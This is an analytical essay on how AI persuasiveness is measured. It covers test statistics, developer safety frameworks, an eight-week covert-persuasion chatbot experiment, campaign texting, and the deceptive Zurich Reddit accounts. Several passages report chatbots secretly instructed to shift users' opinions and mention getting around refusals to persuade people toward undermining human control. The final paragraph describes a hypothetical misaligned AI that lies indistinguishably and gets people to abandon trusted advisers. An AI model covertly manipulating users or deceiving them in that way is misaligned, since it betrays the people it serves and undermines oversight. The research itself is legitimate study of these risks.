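The most direct test is to measure people's opinions before and after they read a model's text or talk to it. In its 2024 study, Anthropic had three people rate each argument. It also showed some participants arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their opinions hardly changed.

OpenAI has used ratings of arguments instead. Its test draws on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. According to Linch, models wrote replies in the forum's style, contractors rated them, and GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile of human replies. When researchers in Zurich secretly posted GPT-4o's replies on the forum, their accounts reached the 98th percentile of real users. On a bell curve, the two scores are 1.3 standard deviations apart. The researchers' accounts used invented personal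 histories, including one as a rape victim, and OpenAI's contractors rated the quality of arguments, not whether the arguments changed their own minds. A percentile also only ranks a model against Reddit users, so a model near the top could become far more persuasive without its score rising much.

OpenAI no longer treats persuasion as one of the main dangers to test for before a release. Its Preparedness Framework still covered persuasion in February 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), but *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) removed it that April. The framework now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI handles persuasion through rules on how its models behave, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

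In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds OpenAI's reasoning unconvincing. He points out that the old framework's highest threshold was a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. He argues that society may need to respond to persuasive AI too, but that this doesn't excuse OpenAI from responding.

A later document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, does list "harmful manipulation" as a risk but sets no levels for it. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often a better defence than testing beforehand. This makes sense for influence campaigns, whose success depends heavily on reach. But monitoring can only catch misuse that has already begun, and it doesn't measure whether a new model is more persuasive.

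Google DeepMind, by contrast, introduced a "critical capability level" for manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. The tests include human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

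Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that the model manipulated people more effectively than a baseline without generative AI, but showed "no significant uplift" over earlier models and stayed below the alert threshold. Google DeepMind describes both the threshold and its assessment as exploratory. In April 2026 it added lower warning levels to its framework, but *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* lists them only for weapons risks and for stealth and situational awareness.

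### How many conversations it takes

The contest between AI and human experts shows how much people's responses vary. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 1,396 conversations with the slowed-down AI and 1,081 with coached debaters, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from -1.7 to 1.6 points. An interval of this kind is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error was about 0.84. The standard deviation follows from that:

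SD = 0.84 ÷ √(1/1,396 + 1/1,081) ≈ 21 points

The variation left after adjusting for people's initial opinions and the issue they discussed is larger than the AI's average effect of about 13 points. Many people must therefore have moved much more than average, and many others hardly at all.

The sample-size formula used earlier for advertising also gives the number of conversations needed to tell two models apart. The last column includes only participants' pay, which would be £12 an hour for a 14-minute conversation.

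| True difference between models | Conversations per model | Pay for both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 280 | £1,600 |
| 1.6 points | 2,800 | £15,000 |
| 0.5 points | 28,000 | £160,000 |

With 1,000 conversations per model, a test would detect a true difference of 1.6 points only 40% of the time, and a difference of 0.5 points only 8% of the time.

Even the largest of these tests costs little compared with training a leading model. Finding enough people may be harder. The test for a 0.5-point difference needs 56,000 conversations, about three times as many as the whole contest with experts. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited as many people for that contest as their budget, schedule and recruitment platform allowed. Still, if differences between people were the only source of noise, a developer could probably afford a test large enough to detect the gain predicted from ten times the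 compute.

### Noise that more participants don't remove

Chen and colleagues' wide interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is mostly due to differences between issues. On the minimum wage alone, Claude's effect was 16.7 points, with a standard error of 1.4. When the researchers added the immigration results, they had more data, but the standard error rose to 5.1.

The average covered only four situations, with Claude arguing for or against each of two policies. Claude moved opinion by 26.2 points when it argued for a policy and 11.8 when it argued against one. If results vary this much, four situations can't give a precise average for political issues in general. By a rough calculation, even an unlimited number of participants would have reduced the standard error only from 5.1 to about 5.0.

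Chen and colleagues originally planned to assume that each model had the same effect in all four situations. That would have given a standard error of about 1.0, because thousands of people discussing two policies would have counted as thousands of separate pieces of evidence about persuasion in general. They were right to change the method, since Claude's effect clearly varied between situations.

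Differences between issues matter less when researchers compare models, because an issue on which people are easy to persuade helps every model. On the minimum wage, Claude led Grok 4 by 6.0 points with a standard error of at most about 2, so that lead is fairly secure. But one model may be better on some issues and worse on others. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2024 experiment on written messages, a tenfold increase in model size added 2.9 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.0 points across issues. A test on only two issues would have a margin of error of at least 2.8 points either way, however many people took part. With ten issues, the margin would be at least 1.2 points.

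Persuasiveness also varies between individual messages. In the same experiment, its standard deviation was 3.4 points between messages, 2.3 between issues and about 1.0 between models after accounting for model size. Each model wrote about 30 messages, so even with unlimited readers, chance differences in the messages would give a comparison of two models a margin of error of about 1.7 points. Detecting a 1.6-point difference reliably would require at least 73 messages per model. Experiments that use conversations largely avoid this problem because the model writes new text for every participant.

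The instructions models receive can completely change how they rank in persuasiveness. In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues told each model either simply to persuade or to persuade with information. The table shows the effect on opinion in percentage points.

| Model | Plain instruction | Instruction to use information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
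| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Of the four models, GPT-5 had the largest effect with the first instruction and the smallest with the second. The standard errors are about 2 to 5 points, so the exact order is uncertain, but GPT-4.1 had also done worse with the second instruction in August. A laboratory that tested only one instruction could conclude that GPT-5 was the most or the least persuasive model, depending on which instruction it used.

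For a safety test, the most relevant figure is the best performance a determined user could get from the model. Anthropic averaged its results over four prompts, which is reasonable for comparing models but understates what each could do with its best prompt. OpenAI treats the result of a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound. Reporting the best score from many prompts overstates performance, as with the winners of A/B tests, unless researchers retest the winning prompt on new participants.

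Refusals can also make a model look less persuasive than it is. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 15% to 20% of the time when asked to persuade people to believe conspiracies or support undermining human control, whereas earlier models almost never refused. If a model moves opinion by 10 points when it tries but refuses a fifth of the time, a test will record an average effect of 8 points, even though someone who found a way around the refusals would still get the full 10.

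People who leave before the final question can bias a comparison. Suppose two chatbots each move opinion by 12 points on average, but one writes such long replies that 3% of people leave, none of whom had changed their minds. The average among those who remain is 12.4 points, so that chatbot wrongly appears 0.4 points more persuasive. Around 5% of participants dropped out of each of the first three studies in the contest with experts, and in two of those studies the rate differed between groups. Dropout at this rate couldn't explain the AI's lead of several points over people, but it could produce much of a half-point difference between two models.

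Some participants may guess which answer the researchers want and give it. Anthropic's control can't rule this out, because someone who politely shifts their answer by a point on the ethics of space exploration won't do so on the freezing point of water. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that politeness is unlikely to explain an effect that people still showed five to ten months later. That argument is more reassuring about the 1.9 points that remained than about the other 11. If people are equally polite to two models, politeness won't bias the comparison between them, but a model that makes its purpose more obvious could still gain an unfair advantage.

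The choice of statistical analysis can matter as much as a new generation of model. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI led the uncoached debaters by 4.6 points in one analysis and by 6.0 in another that combined two studies. Both leads are large, so the main conclusion doesn't change, but the 1.4-point difference is nearly as large as the gain predicted from ten times the compute.

### Three people who seemed to beat the AI

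When researchers test enough persuaders, some will look exceptional by luck. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether any individual human was more persuasive than the AI. They had 318 estimates from 275 people, because 43 debaters took part both before and after coaching. Three estimates were significantly above the AI's average at the 5% level.

If all 318 had been as persuasive as the AI, about 16 (5%) would have passed that test by chance. The best of the three had a P value of 0.010, which would be fairly strong evidence if only one person had been tested. Among 318 equally good persuaders, about three would do at least that well by luck. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a persuader would need a P value below 0.00016 to count as better than the AI.

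The figure of 16 makes three apparent winners look rarer than they were, because most of these people were clearly worse than the AI on average. If everyone had been exactly as good as their group's average, luck would probably have produced only one or two, and three would not be very surprising.

The individual results were so noisy because each estimate came from about 13 conversations on average. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore also applied shrinkage, in this case towards the average for each person's group:

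Adjusted result = group average + *w* × (own result − group average)

The weight *w* depends on how much persuaders truly differ and how noisy each result is:

*w* = (true SD between persuaders)² ÷ [(true SD between persuaders)² + (standard error)²]

Suppose a coached debater moves opinion by 18 points over 25 conversations, compared with 9.7 for the average coached debater and 13.9 for the AI. The SD between conversations is 21 points, so the standard error of the debater's result is 21 ÷ √25, or 4.2. Hackenburg and colleagues' pooled estimate of the true SD between persuaders is only 0.7 points, so *w*, the weight given to the debater's own result, is 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 17.64), or about 0.03. The adjusted result is 9.9 points, so nearly all of the debater's lead over the average was probably luck. The highest adjusted result in the study was also 9.9.

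A persuader would need about 900 conversations before their own record counted as much as the group average. How far each persuader's estimate is pulled toward that average also depends on the estimate of how much people differ, which is itself uncertain. For the uncoached debaters, the statistical model estimated no difference between individuals, and the researchers substituted the pooled figure of 0.7. They calculate that a new persuader from any of these groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of beating the AI, but this assumes that ability follows a bell curve. The data are good evidence about typical debaters and volunteers, but much weaker evidence about whether an extraordinary persuader exists.

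The same reasoning applies to rankings of AI models, although researchers can collect far more conversations for each model. If models' true effects have an SD of 1 point, the true distance of a model from the average should be about 69% of the distance measured in 1,000 conversations. Comparing many models still produces false differences. A study of 24 models allows 276 pairwise comparisons, and about 14 would be statistically significant by chance if every model were equally persuasive.

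### When a safety decision depends on the test

A noisy test can make a developer too relaxed or too cautious, depending on whether it must show that a model is above its safety threshold or below it. For example, a company might set its threshold at 15 points and measure a new model's effect at 13.5. With 1,000 people in each of the treatment and control groups, the 95% interval runs from about 11.7 to 15.3. The company will add safeguards if its rule is to act whenever it can't rule out an effect above the threshold, but not if it acts only when the effect is clearly above it. With 3,000 people per group and the same measured effect, the interval would run from 12.4 to 14.6, and the company could release the model without added safeguards under either rule.

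Google DeepMind's general policy is to treat a model as though it might have reached a critical level if it can't rule that out. OpenAI has sometimes done the same for other risks. This cautious rule gives a company a good reason to run larger tests, because a small test is more likely to delay a safe model. If a company instead holds a model back only when a test shows that it has reached the critical level, a small test makes it easier to proceed.

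Google DeepMind's finding of "no significant uplift" over earlier models may mean only that its test was too small to detect an increase. Suppose a developer tests each release in 1,000 conversations and compares it with the previous one. The developer would miss a real rise of 1.6 points 60% of the time. If its models never became more persuasive, it would still have roughly a one in five chance of reporting at least one significant rise over ten releases.

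Human experiments also take time. Chen and colleagues tested some of the newest models in August 2025, but developers released better ones soon afterwards, so the researchers ran a second experiment in November. Claude Opus 4.5 came out later that month, too late to be included, and the paper is dated March 2026. Linch points out that this delay makes it hard to know how persuasive current systems are. Developers can test a model before release, but OpenAI says it now improves models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It says it therefore needs automated tests that can keep up.

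### Whether a model can replace the participants

Some automated tests use a language model as a judge to score how persuasive an argument is. Others use a model to simulate a participant who gives an opinion before and after reading the argument. Both kinds of test can assess thousands of arguments in an afternoon, at little cost and with very little random noise.

Anthropic tried to automate its 2024 experiment by using models instead of people to score persuasiveness, but the models' scores did not correlate well with human ones. It suggested that models may favour their own arguments, agree too readily with whatever they read, or understand too little about how people respond. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of over 150 papers on persuasion and AI, warns that other models can persuade a model used as a judge, and that models may not be persuaded by the same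 things as people. Asking one model to play a thousand different voters also doesn't provide a thousand independent opinions, because all the answers share that model's mistakes.

Models seem better at describing a conversation than at predicting its effect. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies, and a research assistant rated 100 of them as a check. The two sets of ratings had a significant positive correlation for every strategy, but agreement was lower for some, including hedging. With 100 conversations, a correlation of only 0.2 is statistically significant, and a correlation that size would mean one set of ratings accounts for just 4% of the variation in the other.

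Another approach is to count something that correlates with persuasion. In the contest with experts, the average number of factual claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. A program can count claims automatically, which could cost less than recruiting participants. But the groups ranged from ordinary members of the public to unrestricted AI, and a measure that separates such different groups may not separate two leading models.

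Chen and colleagues found almost no link between a conversation's use of evidence and how far the participant's opinion moved. GPT-5.2 rated each conversation's use of evidence on a five-point scale, and each extra point was associated with a change of 0.007 on the five-point opinion scale (95% interval -0.013 to 0.026). Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, was associated with a change of 0.379, though this may be partly because chatbots suggest actions to people who already seem to agree. A test that measured persuasiveness by counting facts would have given the wrong result for GPT-5, which was less persuasive when instructed to use information.

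Researchers can also train a judge on real changes of opinion, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with the reward model in their 2025 experiments. That model helped commercial chatbots much less than open ones, so such a judge may be least useful for the leading models, where developers most need to detect small differences.

Replacing people with an AI judge is worthwhile only if the judge introduces less error than it removes. A human test with 1,000 conversations per model has a standard error of about 0.94 points, so even a judge with no random noise would be more accurate only if its estimate of the difference between the two models was off by less than that. With 28,000 conversations per model, the threshold falls to about 0.18 points. An error that affects both models equally doesn't affect the comparison, but a judge biased toward its own company's style could consistently rank the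 wrong model first.

For now, automated tests seem most useful for choosing prompts and deciding which models to test on people. They can't show that a new model is one or two points more persuasive unless someone has checked the tests against human results for similarly capable models.

### Ways to make comparisons more precise

Testing both models in the same experiment is often the most useful change. If a developer tests each model separately against its own control group, the comparison includes noise from four groups instead of two. Detecting a 1.6-point difference would then take about 22,000 people instead of 5,500. Separate experiments may also recruit different kinds of people, and larger samples would not correct for that.

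If the developer also wants to know each model's total effect, all the models can share one control group. Testing four models on 1,000 people each takes another 4,000 people if every model has its own control group of the same size, but only 1,000 if they share one. If the people in the shared group happen to give unusual answers, every model's estimated effect will be too high or too low by the same amount, so the ranking won't change.

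Researchers can also ask each person to talk to several models about different issues. Some people are easier to persuade than others, and comparing how models do with the same person removes this source of noise. If these differences between people account for 30% of the variation, the experiment needs 30% fewer conversations. In the contest with experts, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations. The main risk is that an earlier conversation affects a later one, for example because the participant has worked out the purpose of the study. Researchers should randomise the order of the models and check whether the results hold for first conversations alone.

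Covering more issues takes little extra work once the participants have been recruited. A model could spread 2,800 conversations across 50 policies, with 56 on each, instead of across two. If its advantage varied as much between issues as the advantage of larger models did in 2024, the margin of error from the choice of issues would fall from 2.8 points to about 0.6.

Comparing each new model with the same older one would help developers detect slow changes in persuasiveness. Suppose five releases in a row each add one point of persuasion, and the developer compares each with the one before in 1,000 conversations. Each comparison has only about a 19% chance of detecting the rise, so the developer could easily miss all five. Comparing the fifth release with the original model would almost certainly detect the 5-point total. The developer has to retest the original model each time, because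 its old score may not apply to the new participants. An open model is a good reference because anyone can keep an exact copy, even after its developer stops offering it.

Laboratories could also pool their results if they tested some of the same models on some of the same issues. Anthropic published its arguments and ratings in 2024. Hackenburg and colleagues have released their data and code but only 24 example transcripts. They withheld the rest because the conversations often contain personal information and because someone could train a more persuasive model on transcripts labelled with changes of opinion.

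## What happens when people use persuasive AI in ordinary life

In the controlled experiments, everyone who talked to a chatbot had agreed to spend several minutes on an argument the researchers chose. People who open a chatbot at home usually want help with a recipe, a spreadsheet or an email, so it can only try to persuade them if a suitable topic comes up or it raises one uninvited. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues measured how much of the persuasive effect remains under those conditions.

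### Eight weeks of covert argument

In the summer of 2026, the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and invited them to use a new chatbot. It had web search, voice and file upload, like ChatGPT or Claude, and people could import their preferences from the chatbot they already used. About 4,400 signed up. After four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. One group of 1,422 got a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the government to everyone. A control group of 1,106 kept the ordinary chatbot. The other 632 also kept it, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

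The hidden instructions allowed the chatbot to mention basic income only when the conversation had already turned to topics such as jobs, taxes or automation, at most once per conversation, and in a sentence or two. If its closing paragraph brought up basic income in a forced way, a second model deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

Velez and colleagues picked basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits into everyday talk about money. They expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the argument, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic questions on the home page. By the end, 60% had had at least one conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers estimate that reaching 60% without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

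The covert chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 SD (95% interval about 0 to 0.069), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41). On the hypothetical yes-or-no vote, the covert effect was 1 percentage point (-1.6 to 3.7), compared with 21 points for the open conversation.

The covert result is barely statistically significant, and the true effect could be zero. Even the upper end of the interval, 0.069 SD, is less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment also showed no detectable effect and no clear sign that one was building.

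The result can't be due to weak models. In a separate test with 1,000 people, the platform's default model, DeepSeek V3.2, moved opinion on basic income by 0.56 SD in an open conversation, and the optional model, Claude Sonnet 5, moved it by 0.82 SD.

### Exposure, timing and subtlety

The 0.034 SD figure is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes the 40% who never encountered the message. If the chatbot had no effect on those people, its effect on the rest was 0.034 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.057 SD. Velez and colleagues use a stricter definition of exposure, because some people saw only a mention of basic income and no argument for the assigned side. They divide by the 51-percentage-point rise in the share who saw an argument, which gives 0.068 SD.

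| Covert effect | Size in SDs | Open conversation's effect as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| On everyone assigned | 0.034 | 10.5 |
| On people who saw any mention | 0.057 | 6.3 |
| On people who met an argument | 0.068 | 5.3 |
| On people who met an argument, among those with an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 | 2.6 |

The fact that some people never encountered the covert argument therefore explains roughly a factor of two in the difference. Even if everyone had encountered it, the open conversation would still have had five or six times the effect.

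Timing may account for another factor of two. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas many people in the covert group had last read about basic income days or weeks earlier. The last row of the table covers the quarter of respondents who, in the day before the final survey, had a conversation that gave the chatbot an opening to raise basic income. Among them, the estimated effect of reading an argument was about twice as large. This comparison isn't randomised, and people with a recent opening probably used the chatbot more. But the result is consistent with the fading that Chen and colleagues and others have found. A fairer comparison would have measured both groups again a month later. Velez and colleagues planned this but cancelled the second survey because the first effect was so small.

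The remaining factor of 2.6 probably reflects how little the covert chatbot said at a time. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one. People who saw any mention had about 3.7 conversations that included one, on average, so over eight weeks they read perhaps 200 such words, about as many as in the open conversation. This count understates the open conversation's total, because it leaves out the many arguments that don't name the policy. The covert chatbot made its points in fragments, during conversations about something else, and had no chance to answer objections.

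Velez and colleagues also looked at whether more exposure led to more persuasion. The third of users whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings for persuasion averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. This is weak evidence that repetition doesn't help. If each conversation contributed equally to the overall effect, the two groups would differ by only about 0.03 SD, which the experiment was too small to detect.

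Some features of the experiment probably made covert persuasion easier. Opinions on the topic move easily, the researchers paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, and the platform steered them towards economics. Other features made it harder. Participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive content, they had used the chatbot for only a month, and the instructions prioritized subtlety. So the result is good evidence about quiet persuasion on a minor issue, but weaker evidence about how persuasive a company could be if it argued more forcefully, or about the effect of a bias across a chatbot's answers on many subjects.

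The experiment also can't show how much a better model would increase persuasion, because users chose between the two models themselves. In the separate test, Claude's effect was 46% larger than DeepSeek's, though the estimates are rough. If covert persuasion improved by the same percentage, its effect would rise from 0.034 to about 0.050 SD, a gain of 0.016, which is smaller than the experiment's standard error of 0.018.

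### How many voters answer an AI

Before the 2026 midterm elections, a growing number of American political campaigns used chatbots to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes systems that hold thousands of conversations a day using material the campaign has approved. A person usually writes the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies.

Few people use persuasive AI in ordinary life. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters and got just over 10,000 responses.

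| Campaign or company | Sent | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Group supporting Taylor, Wisconsin | 1.1 million people | About 0.9% |
| Vector Political, several campaigns | 2.5 million texts | 0.8% to 1.2% became conversations |
| One midterm campaign | Not stated | 1.7% |
| Washington-focused campaign | 71,000 texts | 2% |

The Vector Political figures come from NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, in which a partner at the company also says that 5% to 10% of people respond. The two claims can both be true if the company texts each person several times, or if many replies never become conversations. The partner adds that 10% to 20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts. These rates imply that between 0.5% and 2% of recipients do so.

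The text campaign's 2% response rate comes from TelcoNews, which reports figures from the companies selling the service. The campaign brought in 115 contributions, about one for every 620 texts. People who donate after a text were probably supporters already, so the donations are poor evidence of persuasion.

These reports count replies and have no control group, so they can't show whether anyone changed their mind. Taylor's easy win doesn't show that the chatbot helped. If each of the 10,000 Wisconsin conversations had raised the chance of voting for Taylor by 5 percentage points, the gain would have been about 500 votes from 1.1 million people.

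### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a chatbot could win a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the published version gives a range of $48 to $75. The chatbots' apparent advantage depends almost entirely on one assumption.

For traditional campaigning, Chen and colleagues considered YouTube ads that viewers can't skip, which cost 5 cents per view. In their survey experiment, the human video still had an effect of about 5 percentage points after five weeks. People pay less attention to ads in real life, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the lowest figure, which reduces the effect to 0.05 percentage points, or one person in 2,000. Persuading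 one person would therefore cost $100.

The researchers spent about $200 on Meta ads to recruit people to talk to the chatbot. This produced 55 conversations at $3.68 each, including computing costs. They assumed that each conversation would have the full 5-point effect, so persuading one person would take 20 conversations and cost $74. Offering people a dollar to talk lowered the cost per person persuaded to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants, lowered it to $48.

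The calculation keeps 1% of the survey effect for ads and 100% for chatbots. At these prices, persuading one person with ads costs $1 divided by the share of the survey effect that remains, or about $7 at the experts' median estimate of 14%. Ads are cheaper than any of the chatbot methods if they keep more than about 2% of their effect. The chatbot effect probably needs a discount too, though perhaps a smaller one, because people choose to talk to chatbots. In the same study, people recruited through Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than people recruited through Meta.

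Using a better model changes the estimate less than changing this assumption does. In the later benchmark by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 raised support for the immigration policy by 22.4 points, compared with about 13 for the older Claude model. If its effect after five weeks were larger by the same proportion, the cost would fall to between $28 and $44. By comparison, using the median expert estimate instead of the lowest makes ads 14 times cheaper.

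The "persuaded voters" in this calculation are people who came to support a policy, and some of them would not change their vote. Chatbots are also limited by how many people they can reach. Chen and colleagues estimate that a month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes, even with the 1% assumption. Having a chatbot talk to every American on Prolific would win about 5,500.

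### Influence operations

Governments that run covert propaganda have fewer scruples than most campaigns, and they have had access to language models for years. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites OpenAI's first report, from 2024, on operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five operations it covered scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

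This supports the view that cheap, fluent text doesn't attract an audience by itself. But the evidence covers only five operations from 2024, so it doesn't show how well later ones have done with better models. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and it can't see those run on other companies' models or on open ones. The scale also measures reach, so a post that changed the minds of the few hundred people who saw it would still get a low score.

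### The argument from attention and trust

Tadepalli concludes that the persuasive power seen in experiments doesn't carry over to the real world. People in a study sign up to listen, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and treat the AI as a trustworthy source. A canvasser at the door or a stranger on social media has none of these advantages. Simon makes a similar argument and adds that changing someone's existing view is even harder than getting their attention. Linch's low estimate of AI persuasiveness is based on the same apparent lack of real-world effects.

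There is strong evidence that persuasive AI often fails to get people's attention. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the argument, even with the platform's help, and about 99% of people texted by campaigns don't start a conversation.

There is less evidence about trust. A woman in Cleveland told NPR that she gets up to five political texts a day and doesn't know who is behind them. Such suspicion presumably makes any argument less effective. In the eight-week experiment, the covert effect was 0.060 SD among people who trusted the chatbot beforehand and 0.021 SD among those who didn't, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

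In the contest between AI and human experts, almost half of the people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI. Some of their initial opinions may have been weakly held, but these people had taken a side, which makes it harder to defend the claim that experiments mostly recruit people with weak opinions.

### What the midterm polls can show

Tadepalli's most ambitious evidence comes from the 2026 midterms, when campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending. Tadepalli argues that if the ads had worked, Republicans should have gained late support that the polls partly missed, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

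This would be good evidence against an enormous effect, such as AI ads shifting support by ten points in the last week, but weak evidence for or against a small one. Suppose a campaign texts every voter, 1% have a conversation, and 5% of those switch sides. Then 0.05% of voters switch, and because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, the margin moves by 0.1 points. Republicans could have gained this much from AI and still finished four points below their polls.

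The inference has other problems. Polls taken after people saw the ads would already include much of their effect, so ads that persuaded voters in September might not make the November result differ from the polls. Parties may also spend more where they expect to struggle. Most political ads have small effects whether or not they are made with AI, so a disappointing result for AI video is weak evidence about AI conversations.

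An experiment would avoid the polling error, but it would need 16 million voters in each group to detect an average effect of 0.05 percentage points with the usual 80% power. That figure is 16 × (50 ÷ 0.05)², because votes for one candidate or the other have a standard deviation of about 50 points. AI persuasion isn't visible in election results, which is what we'd expect whether it has no effect or wins a few hundred or a few thousand votes in each state.

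### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The best-known counterexample is an experiment that University of Zurich researchers ran from November 2024 to March 2025 on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that OpenAI used for its persuasion test. They ran AI accounts there without users' knowledge or consent. According to Linch, the accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of real users and posed as people including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

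*How Far Did They Go?* (2026), which analyses the comments the accounts posted, reports that the researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and that the moderators told users on 26 April. Users objected to the hidden automation, the false identities and the researchers' use of AI to profile them without consent. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, and the draft paper was taken down.

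The objections are well founded. People who shared personal views with a supposed rape victim had no chance to refuse to take part, and some may have been distressed to learn the truth. Velez and colleagues also hid their chatbot's goal, but they told participants in advance that they might encounter persuasive material.

Linch argues that the deception makes the experiment more realistic, since anyone using AI to manipulate people will probably lie too. That is a fair point about trust, because a false identity can give an AI the credibility that an anonymous bot lacks. But although the experiment took place outside the laboratory, it didn't test whether AI can get people's attention. People post on ChangeMyView because they want others to argue with them, and they read the replies, which is true of few other places. The accounts' rank also doesn't show how many minds they changed or for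 how long.

### Stronger persuaders and longer relationships

Another objection is that experiments in ordinary settings haven't tested AI at its most persuasive. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions and didn't train it to persuade. In the laboratory, Hackenburg and colleagues made some open models about a third more persuasive by selecting their best replies, but the same method made commercial models only 6% more persuasive. Nobody has published a comparable test in everyday use. Even a 50% improvement would raise the covert effect to only about 0.05 SD.

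A company could get a larger effect by having its chatbot argue more often and more openly, but it might lose users. Even the restrained version made people somewhat more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend (by 0.11 SD in each case). They didn't use it noticeably less during the experiment, though they were being paid. The researchers also compared covert replies to 437 real opening messages with replies written under openly persuasive instructions. A model trained to predict users' preferences picked the covert reply 67% of the time.

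Long relationships with AI could affect persuasion more than better arguments do. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) suggests that people who treat AI systems as assistants, colleagues or romantic partners may come to trust them and defer to them. It also raises the possibility that AI adds little to what advertisers, campaigns and governments can already do. In the eight-week experiment, average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale over the first month, but later persuasion showed no clear weekly growth. Weeks with a new chatbot are a poor test of what might happen after five years with one that has information about a person's health, work and marriage. The effect of such a relationship on political or commercial persuasion has not yet been measured.

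### When the chatbot is where people look things up

Some people bring political questions to chatbots themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter, undecided in the Los Angeles mayoral primary, who asked Claude and was advised to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. At that rate, a billion conversations would include about 100,000 requests for voting advice, from people who are already paying attention.

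Researchers have more often measured what chatbots tell people than how those answers affect them. Fortune (2025) reports on a study of 16 million chatbot answers about the 2024 election, which found that the traits models associated with each candidate changed during the campaign. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes research on the Georgia Senate race in which chatbots kept citing Jon Ossoff's website because its policy pages were detailed and clearly labelled. Neither result shows whether any voter changed their mind.

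The closest thing to a measurement is a pilot that Velez and colleagues ran on their platform before the main experiment. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. For a random half, the chatbot argued that social media is good for mental health and steered web searches towards supporting evidence. The rest got a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 SD, five times the covert effect in the main experiment. The effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and was no longer detectable after nine.

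The one-sided version had a longer-lasting effect on one belief. Eight weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, people who had received that version were still about 0.1 SD less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. This might be because most people can compare a chatbot's opinion of social media with their own experience, but depend on others to learn what scientists think. The researchers hadn't registered the analysis in advance, and this was one of five questions asked in several surveys, so the finding needs to be replicated.

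*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* takes the idea much further by imagining an AI that supplies most of what people read. Its lies would look just like its helpful answers, and several apparently independent sources would confirm them. The post argues that such an AI could persuade most people to do something slightly crazy, such as abandoning a trusted adviser, though not to believe that 1 + 1 = 3. This argument is about future systems and isn't based on measurements. People in the social media pilot could still check the chatbot's claims against a newspaper or a search engine, but in the post's scenario those sources would repeat the AI's claims.
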